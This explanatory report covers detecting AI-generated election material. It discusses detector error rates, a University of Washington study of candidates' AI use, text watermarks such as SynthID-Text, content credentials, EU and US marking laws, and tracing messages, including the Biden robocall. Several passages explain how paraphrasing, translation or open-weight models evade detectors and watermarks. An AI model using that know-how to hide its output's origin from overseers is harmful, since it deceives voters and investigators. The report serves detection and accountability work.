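Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on human texts and its accuracy on AI texts. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two kinds of writing differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. People and models would both write "Polls close at 8 tonight. Can we count on you?" If TV for such reminders were 0.2, no detector could exceed 60% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

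Detectors can sometimes classify even short texts. Ren and colleagues classified single sentences from scientific abstracts almost perfectly with a detector trained on the same kind of sentence from the same model. An investigator might do this for campaign texts, given enough examples known to come from people and from the suspected model. Joining fifteen texts into one document would meet the 70-token minimum, but commercial detectors are trained mostly on continuous prose, and their accuracy on such a document is unknown. A long conversation with a texting agent is more promising if the investigator submits only the agent's side.

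### Images and video

Older image detectors look for traces left by the generator. *EvoGuard* (2026) lists frequency patterns characteristic of a particular generator, and textures left when a generator enlarges a small internal image to full size. These detectors often fail on degraded images and on images from generators they were not trained on. An advert that reaches an investigator as a compressed screenshot may have lost the traces.

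A newer approach is to show the image to a general-purpose model and ask whether it is real. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that the best models beat the average adult of any age measured. But 15 of the 19 models tested were worse at spotting portraits from ChatGPT than ones from Google's Imagen 3, so a detector's accuracy depends on which generator a campaign used. When the researchers repeated identical questions 15 days later, OpenAI's models changed 9–12% of their answers, while the most stable models changed no more than 2%.

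Video detectors have a similar problem with new generators. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on fake footage from nine sources. Six of them also had results on a common public benchmark. The correlation between their ranking on that benchmark and their ranking on the new footage was only 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order. An election authority that bought the top detector on the benchmark could end up with one of the worst for videos in the campaign it oversees.

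### 12,977 American candidates

In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) of the University of Washington used detectors to measure how much AI content American campaigns publish. They listed 12,977 candidates for Congress, state legislatures, governor, state attorney general and mayor between 2023 and 2025. They collected text from the candidates' websites, text and images from their X accounts, and emails from a public archive. They had website text from 6,511 candidates but emails from only 289.

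The researchers ran the AI-text detector Pangram 3 on text of at least 70 tokens and counted "mixed" verdicts as AI. For images, they used GPT-5.4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model. They chose widely available tools because regulators and journalists would probably use the same ones.

| Share flagged as AI | Websites | X | Emails | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 7.5% of 12,206 | 8.2% of 15,714 | 3.7% of 2,076 | 7.6% of 29,996 |
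| Images | 10.5% of 464 | 6.1% of 104,098 | Not collected | 6.1% of 104,562 |

The 10.5% for website images is not comparable with the other figures, because the researchers collected those images only from candidates whose text Pangram had already flagged. The minimum length also affected the sample from X, which contains images from 1,906 candidates but text from only 696, probably because most posts were too short.

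The researchers combined the text and image results into a score from 0 to 1 for each campaign. Average scores rose between 2024 and 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House, although the House had only a handful of special elections in 2025. Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers, and Republicans about 5% higher than Democrats.

The researchers found almost no disclosure of AI use. One website had a general statement that it contained AI content, and none of the 505 X posts with flagged images that they checked by hand had a disclosure from the candidate or the platform.

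Twenty-six states had passed laws on deceptive AI content in elections by the end of 2025, and *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) put the number at more than 30 by June 2026. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates in a state before and after its law took effect, and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. Across all offices, they found no link between a law and the amount of AI content. Candidates for federal office scored slightly lower for AI content under a law, but this was one of four related comparisons and its confidence interval only just excluded zero. The researchers do not claim that the laws caused the difference. Most of the laws cover only deceptive content, so there is little reason to expect them to stop a candidate from using a model to write a policy page.

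The researchers also checked for AI use by matching their candidates to federal spending reports and those of four states, and found 129 who had reported paying for AI tools. About half of them had no flagged content. The paper gives this share as 48%, but elsewhere says that 54% had at least one flagged item, which would leave 46%. This is poor evidence that the detectors missed half the AI users, because the most common purchases included Calltime AI and Otter AI, which the paper describes as tools for outreach or logistics. Only four candidates had paid for tools that generate images or other media.

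### Correcting for the detector's errors

The 7.6% and 6.1% are the shares that the detectors flagged, and some flags are mistakes. The flagged share is made up of AI items that the detector caught and human items that it wrongly flagged:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share),

where specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. Solving for the true share gives

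true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Gueorguieva and colleagues report the flagged shares but did not make the corrections below. The corrections assume that a detector's error rates on campaign material are the same as in the test that measured them.

For text, correcting the 7.6% flagged share for the error rates Epoch AI found for Pangram changes it little. If Pangram never flags a human text and misses 6% of AI ones, the true share is 0.076 / 0.94 = 8.1%. If it misses no AI texts but wrongly flags 0.6% of human ones, the true share is 7.0%. The correction would be far larger if campaigns had used a model that Pangram had not yet learned to recognise. At the 34% sensitivity that Ren and colleagues found for GPT-5.4 at its release, the true share would be about 22%, but the campaign material dates from before that release. The posts on X, more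 than half of the texts, averaged only 125 tokens and are the weakest part of the estimate.

The image result is much less secure. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images from an earlier study of X posts about the 2024 presidential election, half labelled as AI and half not. It agreed with the labels for 78.3% of the images, missed AI images in 16.5% of cases and wrongly flagged others in 5.2%. These three figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all 340 images. Each half had 170 images, so the error rates within each half are twice as high. The model missed 33% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the others. At those rates,

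true share = (0.061 + 0.896 − 1) / (0.67 + 0.896 − 1) = −0.043 / 0.566 = −7.6%.

A detector with a false-positive rate of 10.4% would have flagged 10.4% of the images even if all were real, so a result of 6.1% cannot be distinguished from zero. The share of AI images cannot be negative, so the false-positive rate for the campaign images must have been lower than in the test. The estimate depends almost entirely on how much lower. The miss rate stays at 33% throughout the table.

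| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected share of AI images | Share of flagged images that are AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 85% |
| 3% | 4.8% | 53% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 19% |
| 6.1% | 0% | 0% |

Chance probably does not explain the gap between the test and the campaign images. With only 170 images in the non-AI half, the true false-positive rate for such images could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 16%, but even 7% is too high to fit the result. The two collections may differ, since campaign accounts presumably post many plain photographs of rallies and handshakes, which may be easier to recognise as real than what ordinary users share about a presidential election. Some of the test labels may also be wrong, because the earlier study produced them with another OpenAI model that made some mistakes. Researchers could measure the error rates on the campaign images directly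 by having people check a few hundred of them, both flagged and unflagged.

The researchers call GPT-5.4-mini "conservative" because, on a test set that was half AI images, it missed more AI images than it wrongly flagged real ones. At the same error rates, if only 50 of 1,000 images were AI, it would miss about 17 of them and wrongly flag about 99 real ones.

This also weakens the finding on disclosure. If the false-positive rate were 5%, only about 100 of the 505 flagged images that the researchers checked by hand would be AI, and the rest would have had nothing to disclose. Counting a candidate as an AI user because of one flagged item is even riskier. Candidates with images on X averaged 55 each, and with a false-positive rate of 1%, a candidate with 55 real photographs would have about a 42% chance of at least one false flag.

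### Counts that rely on human checkers

Other researchers have kept false alarms down by having people check what the software finds. For the German federal election of February 2025, a team including Fabio Votta built the CampAIgn Tracker, which monitored more than 3,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts of parties and leading candidates. Software picked out posts with possible AI images or video, and trained experts checked them. AlgoSoc (2025) reported that the tracker found 73 AI-generated posts by the day after the vote, and that 86% of them lacked proper labels.

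Checking removes false alarms but does not find the posts that the software missed, so 73 is a minimum. ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025) counted 883 posts with AI content by German far-right accounts since April 2023, including more than 50 by AfD accounts in October 2024 alone. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, covered a longer period and also looked at X, TikTok and YouTube, so the figures do not contradict each other. Still, quoting only the 73 would give a poor idea of how much AI content the German far right had published. *CampAIgn Tracker for the Dutch 2025 elections* describes a later version of the tracker that added TikTok and X.

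In the United States, the Wesleyan Media Project tracks political advertising on television and online. Its count of adverts that use AI relies on news reports, the advertising data firm AdImpact, disclaimers in the adverts, and staff who watch for AI visuals. The early figures come from the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the October figures come from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

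| Count published in 2026 | AI adverts found | Spending on them | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| October (adverts to 11 October) | 220 | More than $137 million | Under 30% |

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the election, takes its total from the journalism institute Poynter, which had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. Closer attention may explain some of this more than 3,000-fold increase, but it could hardly explain most of it.

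The growth in adverts without a disclaimer is harder to interpret. Searching for disclaimers finds adverts that have them, but an undisclosed advert is counted only if a journalist, AdImpact or a member of staff notices it. The true share without a disclaimer is therefore probably higher than the reported one. For the same reason, the count is more likely to include a conspicuous fake, such as the advert in which an AI-generated James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, delivered an invented monologue, than an AI-generated handshake that replaced stock footage.

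Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81% of the adverts in the October count and 88% of the spending. The project does not count text messages, so it does not measure which party uses AI more in private channels. The publicised cases in those channels were on the Democratic side.

### What a positive result leaves unproved

None of these counts measures tailoring. The 220 adverts in Wesleyan's October count had cost more than $600,000 each on average, which is what a campaign spends to show the same video to many people. A candidate's website usually shows the same AI-written policy page to every visitor.

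Even if a detector correctly flagged the text the retired nurse received about her hospital as AI-written, the result would also not show whether the committee had sent the same words to the whole county.

A flag also doesn't show how much of the message came from the model. A member of staff may have written the argument and asked a model to shorten it, or run a finished draft through Grammarly, which 16 of the 129 paying candidates had bought. Gueorguieva and colleagues counted "mixed" texts as AI, which makes sense for measuring how widespread AI is but would be unfair as evidence that a particular candidate let a machine write a speech. A consultant or web designer may also have used the model without the candidate knowing.

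Flagging a text as AI-written also doesn't identify who sent it. Even a watermark, which may identify the model, would not show who prompted it. To find that out, an investigator has to trace the phone number, the account and the payments.

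## Watermarks and content credentials

AI detectors often fail on short messages and on text from new models. Some companies that run models provide other evidence by watermarking the output or attaching content credentials to the file, either of which can link a message to that company's tools. The absence of these marks is much weaker evidence, because many tools don't add them and ordinary handling can destroy them.

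### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to mark text. A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each step. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens. It adds a small bonus to the green tokens' scores, so the model picks them more often. The bonus rarely changes the choice when only one word makes sense, so after "Barack" the model will write "Obama" whatever its colour.

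Anyone with the key can recreate each division later and count the green tokens, without running the model. The detector then calculates

z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)),

where *g* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the share of green tokens expected in unmarked text. The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts, and the bottom line is the usual size of chance variation.

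If γ is 0.25 and half the tokens in a message are green, a 30-token message has 15 green tokens, compared with 7.5 expected by chance, so z = 7.5 / 2.37 ≈ 3.2. The exact binomial probability that an unmarked text of this length has at least 15 green tokens is about 0.0027. An authority that checked a million unmarked messages of this length and flagged those with 15 or more green tokens would wrongly flag about 2,700.

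The 300-token message has 150 green tokens where chance predicts 75, so z = 75 / 7.5 = 10. Fewer than one in a billion billion unmarked texts would score this high. Both messages have the same proportion of green tokens, but the excess over chance grows in proportion to length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of length.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging text only when z is above 4, which they equate with a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. That rate comes from the normal curve, which is a poor guide for short messages. With 30 tokens and γ at 0.25, z passes 4 at 17 green tokens, and the exact chance of a false positive is about 22 in 100,000, roughly seven times the stated rate. An expert witness should therefore calculate the exact rate for a campaign text.

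An investigator can combine the evidence from several texts in one campaign. Ten different 30-token texts, each half green, together give the same z of 10 as a single 300-token text. The investigator has to leave out the first token of each text, because its colour depends on a prompt they don't have. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting repeated phrases only once, because the same pair of words always gets the same colour. So 50,000 copies of one 30-token text provide no more evidence than a single copy. Individually written texts provide far more, so writing to each voter separately makes a campaign easier to identify by its watermark.

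### Which companies mark their output

Google has used a related method, SynthID-Text, in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). The software draws several candidate tokens according to the model's own probabilities, gives each a score based on the key and the preceding tokens, and runs a knockout tournament in which higher scores tend to win. A detector with the key recalculates the scores and averages them. In the standard configuration, any one reply is as probable as it would have been without the watermark. Google found no difference in users' ratings of marked and unmarked replies across nearly 20 million live responses.

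Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists many older models as well, and says marking applies worldwide, including to customers who use Claude through their own software or another company's cloud. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer has changed certain settings.

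According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began adding SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026, alongside the content credentials it already used, and to audio in July. On 5 October it extended watermarking to text "in the EU", so text that an American committee generates with an OpenAI model for American voters may carry no watermark. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs were also adopting SynthID.

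Anthropic listed its Sonnet 5 model as unmarked on 23 September 2026 and as marked by 8 November, five days after the American midterm elections of 3 November. If a consultant used Sonnet 5 to write campaign texts in late October, a negative result from Anthropic's detector would mean little unless the company said exactly when marking began. The AI texts in Wisconsin's judicial election in April predate Anthropic's watermark.

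### Who can check a text

Anyone can check an image or audio file with OpenAI's public tool, but it recognises only OpenAI's marks. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, reports that anyone can upload an image or video to Gemini and ask whether AI made it. Text is harder to check. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, and organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers and independent researchers have to apply to use it. A voter who wants to check a message would have to ask one of these organisations to do it.

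Outsiders have struggled to establish even whether a model has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to do so for Claude without the key. The test asked the model to finish a sentence with one of four fruits after a string of digits. If a watermark is active, the digits should affect which fruit the model favours, however the sentence begins. Ten versions of a published test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked, although the same test worked on a small model that Desyatirikov had watermarked.

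A redesigned test found a strong effect on Fable, but the model refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were concentrated on certain digits, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. In November, after Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 as marked, that model showed a similar effect, which had been absent in September. Haiku 4.5, also newly listed, showed none. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the likeliest explanation for Fable's behaviour but concludes that only Anthropic's detector can settle the question. An investigator with one campaign text has much less evidence than this audit, which could put thousands of questions to the model.

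The company that made the model also runs the test, so a campaign that disputes a result has to rely on the company's own tools. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no company has published how it calibrates its detector or how often the detector is wrong. Without those figures, an expert cannot calculate a likelihood ratio for a positive result.

About 190 organisations have signed the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signatories must let authorities, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups use their detectors free of charge. On request, they must also provide each result as a signed file with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of the content checked, which would help prove in court exactly what somebody had tested. The code does not require signatories to publish their detectors' error rates.

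A text watermark can outlast a model provider's logs if somebody keeps the text and the provider can still read the watermark. The code requires any new detector to read content marked earlier, and a provider that withdraws its detector without replacing it must give it to the authorities.

For now, an investigator who doesn't know which model a campaign used has to ask each company in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a common way of directing these queries. If ten companies' detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, checking an unmarked text with all ten would also have nearly a 10% chance of producing at least one false match.

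### Short texts and edited texts

Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of marked 200-token passages, at a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. Nemecek and colleagues got much weaker results from SynthID-Text. They had two open-weight models answer 500 questions using Google's public code, and set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked text. It caught 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400. The results differ partly because the green-list bonus that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used multiplies a green token's odds by about seven, whereas SynthID-Text in this configuration leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Google's and Anthropic's own detectors may also do better than the simple one in this test.

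The invented committee's texts are under 50 words, or perhaps 60 tokens. If the average score rises with the square root of length, a detector that catches 39% of 200-token passages would catch about 11% of 60-token ones. This estimate is rough, because detection rose more slowly between 200 and 400 tokens than the rule predicts. A positive result would be 11 times as probable for a marked text (11%) as for an unmarked one (1%). A negative result would be nearly as probable for a marked text (89%) as for an unmarked one (99%), so it is almost no evidence that a text is unmarked.

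Ordinary editing weakens the evidence further, especially in short texts. Suppose a campaign worker replaces a fifth of the tokens in the two half-green messages. In the green-list scheme, each replacement can also disturb the next token, so up to 40% of the tokens fall back to the chance rate of 25% green. At that limit, the 300-token message has about 120 green tokens and a z of 6, which is still very strong evidence. The 30-token message has about 12 green tokens and a z of 1.9, and roughly 5% of unmarked texts of that length would score at least as high.

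In their review of the research, Nemecek and colleagues find that watermarks mostly survive light edits, but that rewriting by another model weakens them substantially and translation removes them. According to a theoretical result in *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026), no strong text watermark can withstand somebody who keeps adapting their efforts to remove it. This matters more for covert operators than for ordinary campaigns, which wanted cheaper texts and have no reason to remove watermarks.

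A positive watermark result, like one from an AI detector, doesn't show how much of the message the model wrote. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the mark attaches only to words Claude chose. If Claude proofread a speech that a candidate wrote, it may have changed too few words for the watermark to be detected. If Claude translated the same speech into Spanish, it would choose every word, so the translation could test positive although a person wrote the argument. An investigator should therefore ask for earlier drafts before concluding that a model wrote a message.

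### What content credentials record

Content credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a tool creates an image, it attaches a note to the file and signs the note with a private key. The signature covers the note and a fingerprint of the image, so anybody with the matching public certificate can check which company signed the note and that nobody has altered the file since. The European code encourages companies to record their name, the name of the AI system and the time of creation. Anthropic's credential records that Claude made or processed the file, but it contains nothing that identifies the user.

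A valid credential is strong evidence of which company's tool processed an image, because forging one would require the company's signing key, but it is weaker evidence that the image is fake. A campaign might have used an AI tool to resize a genuine photograph of a rally, and the resized copy could carry the same kind of credential as an invented scene. Comparing the copy with the original photograph would show whether the image is fake.

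Credentials are easy to lose by accident because they are stored alongside the image rather than in it. OpenAI warns that uploading, resizing, changing the file format or taking a screenshot can remove them. An image watermark is more likely to survive these changes, though OpenAI's announcement gives no figures.

| What happens to the content | Text watermark | Image watermark | Content credentials |
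|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody copies or forwards the text | Survives | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Somebody uploads the image to a platform | Not applicable | Usually survives | Often lost |
| Somebody takes a screenshot | Survives, because the words are the same | Often survives | Lost |
| Somebody sends it as a text message | Survives, but the text may be too short to test | May survive compression | Plain text cannot carry them, and a picture message may lose them |
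| Somebody rewrites the text | Weakened or lost | Not applicable | Not applicable |

An investigator should therefore ask for the original image file, from the campaign or its designer if necessary, because the copy on a voter's phone may have lost its credentials. The platform may also hold a record. Meta's automatic "AI info" labels depend on signals of this kind, so a label on the original advert suggests that the uploaded file still had a mark, even if the copy available to download today has none.

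For text messages the choice is simpler. The code accepts a watermark alone for free-form text, because plain text has nowhere to store metadata.

### Open-weight models

The hypothetical committee could also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computer. SynthID-Text adds its watermark while the software is choosing tokens, and whoever runs an open-weight model controls that software. Google has publicly released its watermarking code, but the committee would have no reason to use it. Researchers have trained models to reproduce a watermark without the extra software, so a developer could build one into the weights before release, but few operators who wanted to stay hidden would choose such a model.

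Content credentials have a similar gap, because a signature is only as trustworthy as its signing key is secure. The European code recognises that a tool running on the user's own computer may have no secure way to store that key. The makers of many image tools also have little incentive to mark their output, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*.

Watermarks and content credentials are likely to identify campaigns that openly use well-known commercial tools, and to miss operators who plan to hide. If no company's detector recognises a text, it may come from a person, a model that doesn't watermark its output, or a model whose watermark was too faint to detect. A watermark test cannot distinguish between these cases, but an AI detector that needs no embedded signal might.

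### Legal duties to mark content

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came to market on or after that date. An amendment that took effect in July gave older systems until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), so the duty now covers old and new systems. Cobalt, another law firm, notes that nobody has to mark content that was already in circulation before 2 August. The rule therefore does not cover the AI-generated videos in Hungary's April election.

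The code's wording suggests that many campaign texts may also escape watermarking. It exempts "very short text" and requires a watermark on text longer than 200 tokens. A 60-token text message is probably exempt, though a company can go further than the code requires, as Anthropic does by marking all the text its supported models generate. Following the code also doesn't conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

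According to Conventus Law, a company that sells a product built on another company's model, such as a texting agent, can itself count as a provider under the Act, responsible for both marking and detection. Under the code, the seller may rely on the original company's watermark but remains responsible for the result. An EU regulator investigating an AI texting campaign could therefore ask the vendor how to detect the agent's output.

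Campaigns have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duty for text generally covers only published text that informs the public about matters of public interest. It does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A committee that sent 50,000 unreviewed messages could hardly claim the review exception, but it might argue that private messages are not published.

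American rules are narrower than the EU's. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in the same week of August 2026, requires companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must include the company's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. From January 2027, amendments will also bar large platforms from knowingly stripping this data. The Act doesn't cover text, so it would not help with the committee's messages.

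Colorado's metadata rule applies to campaigns rather than AI companies. A 2024 law on deepfakes of candidates requires the disclosure to appear in the file's metadata also, with the tool used and the date and time of creation. This metadata would be valuable evidence if it survived, but an investigator with only a screenshot would not have it. The original file would show whether the campaign had complied.

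### From the company to the customer

A watermark is evidence that a particular company's model helped produce a message, but not that anyone tailored the message to its reader. Whether it can identify the customer depends on its design. The published version of SynthID-Text carries no information beyond its presence, but other schemes can embed a short code such as an account number. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) is part of research on tying marked text to individual accounts.

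A company could also identify customers without embedding a code, by giving each one a different key and checking which key fits a text. Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key could identify a user or organisation. Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders can neither confirm nor refute this claim, because no test of the text alone can distinguish one shared key from many separate ones. An auditor would have to inspect how the company manages its keys.

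Even with separate keys, a single short campaign text would be a poor way to identify a customer. If a company with a million customers tested the 30-token message with 15 green tokens against every customer's key, about 2,700 other customers' keys would score at least as high by chance. Testing a 300-token text, or a batch of short texts from the same sender, would reduce the expected number of false matches to practically zero.

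Images may be quicker to trace. If a company records which account received each of the unique identifiers that California requires, an identifier found in a campaign picture could identify the account. Without an identifier or separate keys, the mark can be traced only to the company, and any link to a customer has to come from the company's logs.

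## Tracing a message to the people who ran it

Even when an AI company's logs link a message to a customer, that customer could be a freelancer working for a consultant who works for a campaign. Tracing the message to the people who ran it takes four steps.

| Step | Evidence that can establish it | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A watermark, content credentials, or a style that matches samples from a known model | Confusing a model with another trained on its output |
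| Account | A stored output that matches the message and predates it | Treating somebody who pasted in a copy as the author |
| Operator | Registration details, payments, connection records, working documents | Assuming the account holder gave the orders |
| Sponsor | Contracts, invoices, bank records, instructions, testimony | Assuming that whoever benefits must have paid |

A message also has a sending account, such as a phone number or an advertiser's profile. An investigator can trace that account to the operator and sponsor without knowing which model wrote the message.

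### Recognising a model by its style

To identify which model wrote a text, researchers collect samples from several candidate models and train a classifier to tell them apart. AI detectors work in much the same way, but they only distinguish human writing from AI writing.

One campaign text gives a classifier little evidence of which model wrote it. In an invented example, model A ends 60% of its campaign texts with a question and model B ends 40% with one. A text that ends with a question is then only 1.5 times as probable from A as from B. If 120 of 200 texts end with a question, that result is 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million, times as probable from A as from B.

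That figure assumes that the texts are independent and that the sender's prompt didn't specify the ending. If the prompt asked for a closing question, both models would supply one and the ratio would be 1. An investigator should therefore compare the campaign's texts with samples generated by each model from similar prompts. A classifier also tends to assign a text from an unfamiliar model to whichever candidate it most resembles, unless "none of these" is an option. Even if the classifier identifies the right model, that model may have millions of customers who could have generated the message.

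Synthetic voices can also carry traces of the tool that made them. The security company Pindrop concluded from the recording alone that ElevenLabs software had generated the fake Biden voice in the New Hampshire robocall of January 2024, and the man who made the recording later confirmed it. Such confirmation is rare, and one correct result doesn't show how often the method is wrong.

### Searching what an AI company has stored

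An AI company can search for a suspect message among the texts its model has produced. Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed this in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (2023), after showing that a program that rewords text could defeat the AI detectors they tried. In their scheme, the company stores every output, finds the one closest in meaning to the message, and flags a match if the two are similar enough. With 15 million stored outputs, the search caught 80–97% of reworded texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones.

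Tracing a message requires finding the account that generated it as well as establishing that a model wrote it, and a generic message may match many accounts. Suppose a company stores the outputs of a million accounts, and one account in a thousand has produced something close to "Polls close at 8 tonight. Can we count on you?" A search would return about 1,000 accounts. If a second text from the same campaign were equally common, and its matches were unrelated to those of the first, only about one account would match both by chance. A third such text would cut the expected number of chance matches to 0.001. These figures are optimistic, because a consultant who writes for several campaigns is more likely to match more than one text.

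AI-personalised messages are much easier to search for. A text to a 62-year-old retired nurse about her hospital closing probably resembles the output of only one account.

A voter or journalist might paste a suspicious message into a chatbot and ask it to correct or repeat the text, which would leave a near-identical output in an innocent account. The company should therefore check that the matching output was generated before the message went out and that the user had not supplied the wording.

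OpenAI appears to make such comparisons already. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) states that none of the accounts in one suspicious network on X seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) makes a similar statement about the articles on a fake institute's website. Neither report explains how the company searched or how often its search is wrong.

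A search that finds nothing means little if the company's logs have expired, and it can't exclude a different company's model.

### Account data and coordinated behaviour

Once an AI company has found an account, it can examine the registration email, payment method, internet connections and prompts, some of which are much stronger evidence than others. In a hacking case described by OpenAI (2025), someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that, according to outside reports, had also been used to send phishing messages. This is strong evidence that the same operator was behind both, because registering normally requires access to the inbox.

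Language and location are weaker evidence of who ran a campaign. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, so operators there connect through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. A Russian-language prompt sent through a VPN could come from a state employee in Moscow or from an emigrant in Berlin who values privacy.

The most informative evidence in OpenAI's June 2026 report came from the operators' paperwork. One group, spreading complaints about the effect of American data centres on electricity bills, had ChatGPT edit its work reports. It also uploaded a document on its objectives and on avoiding detection by social media platforms. OpenAI judged that the group was probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial-level government clients, but did not name the company or the clients.

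Investigators can also look for accounts that behave as if one person controls them. In the same report, OpenAI linked two sets of X accounts because they had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. The accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI found that every account quoting the post looked fake, which makes coincidence a poor explanation, even though many genuine accounts are also new with few followers and genuine users often quote the same post. X had also suspended the accounts without OpenAI's involvement, although it may have acted on the same visible signs.

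Coordination of this sort suggests common control but doesn't identify who has it. The identical videos on two of the anonymous Hungarian pages likewise didn't show who ran them.

AI also makes coordination harder to see from outside, because accounts no longer need to repeat one another's wording. The model provider may see a connection that the platforms can't. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, linked to the Russian network Rybar, that wrote batches of short comments. Accounts on X and Telegram that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world then posted them. The comments would have looked to readers like unrelated opinions, but OpenAI had them all in the same set of ChatGPT accounts.

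### The New Hampshire robocall

Investigators should be able to trace bulk texts to an organisation through sender registration, though possibly only to a consultancy. To trace a phone call, they have to ask each phone company who passed the call to it, working backwards to the caller.

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of people received a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. This account of how investigators traced the calls comes mostly from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, explained its penalty.

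The caller ID falsely showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot. At about 6:17 p.m. a stranger rang the number to ask about the call, and ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers followed by about 8 p.m. These calls alerted the former chair, who had good reason to complain and reported the matter to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

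The Industry Traceback Group, the consortium that traces illegal calls for American phone companies, found that many of the calls had entered the network through the carrier Lingo Telecom. Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation. Life identified the user of its equipment as Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, and Voice Broadcasting's client was Steve Kramer, a political consultant. The group answered the FCC's subpoena ten days after the calls, and Life answered a week after that. Spoofing changes the displayed number but not the carriers' records of where a call came from, although Kramer had told the man who made the recording that nobody could trace a spoofed call.

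Subpoenas then produced the emails. On Saturday 20 January, Kramer sent a script to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI tools. The acquaintance sent back two versions of the fake recording 76 minutes later, and Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150 through Venmo. Kramer sent Voice Broadcasting the recording, a list of Democratic voters, the times to call and, on Sunday, the number to display. By 7:12 p.m. that Sunday, the company had made 9,581 calls.

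The acquaintance, a magician from New Orleans, told NBC News his story on 23 February and said he had been asked to delete the emails. Kramer accepted responsibility three days later. By then Life had given the FCC Kramer's name, so the investigation had not depended on either man coming forward. The FCC cited Pindrop's analysis and the NBC report to identify the voice tool.

Who sponsored the calls is the least certain part of the case. Kramer said he had acted for nobody else and had wanted to provoke regulation of AI. The campaign of Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, had contracted Kramer to get Phillips onto the ballot in two other states, but Kramer said the campaign knew nothing about the calls. The $150 payment to the magician led back only to Kramer's family. That is consistent with his account, but the payment is too small to show much about who else might have been involved.

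The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was serious. The same formula would have given about $19.2 million for all 9,581 calls. The offence was using a false caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm, so the FCC could have fined him even if a human impressionist had recorded the message. Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

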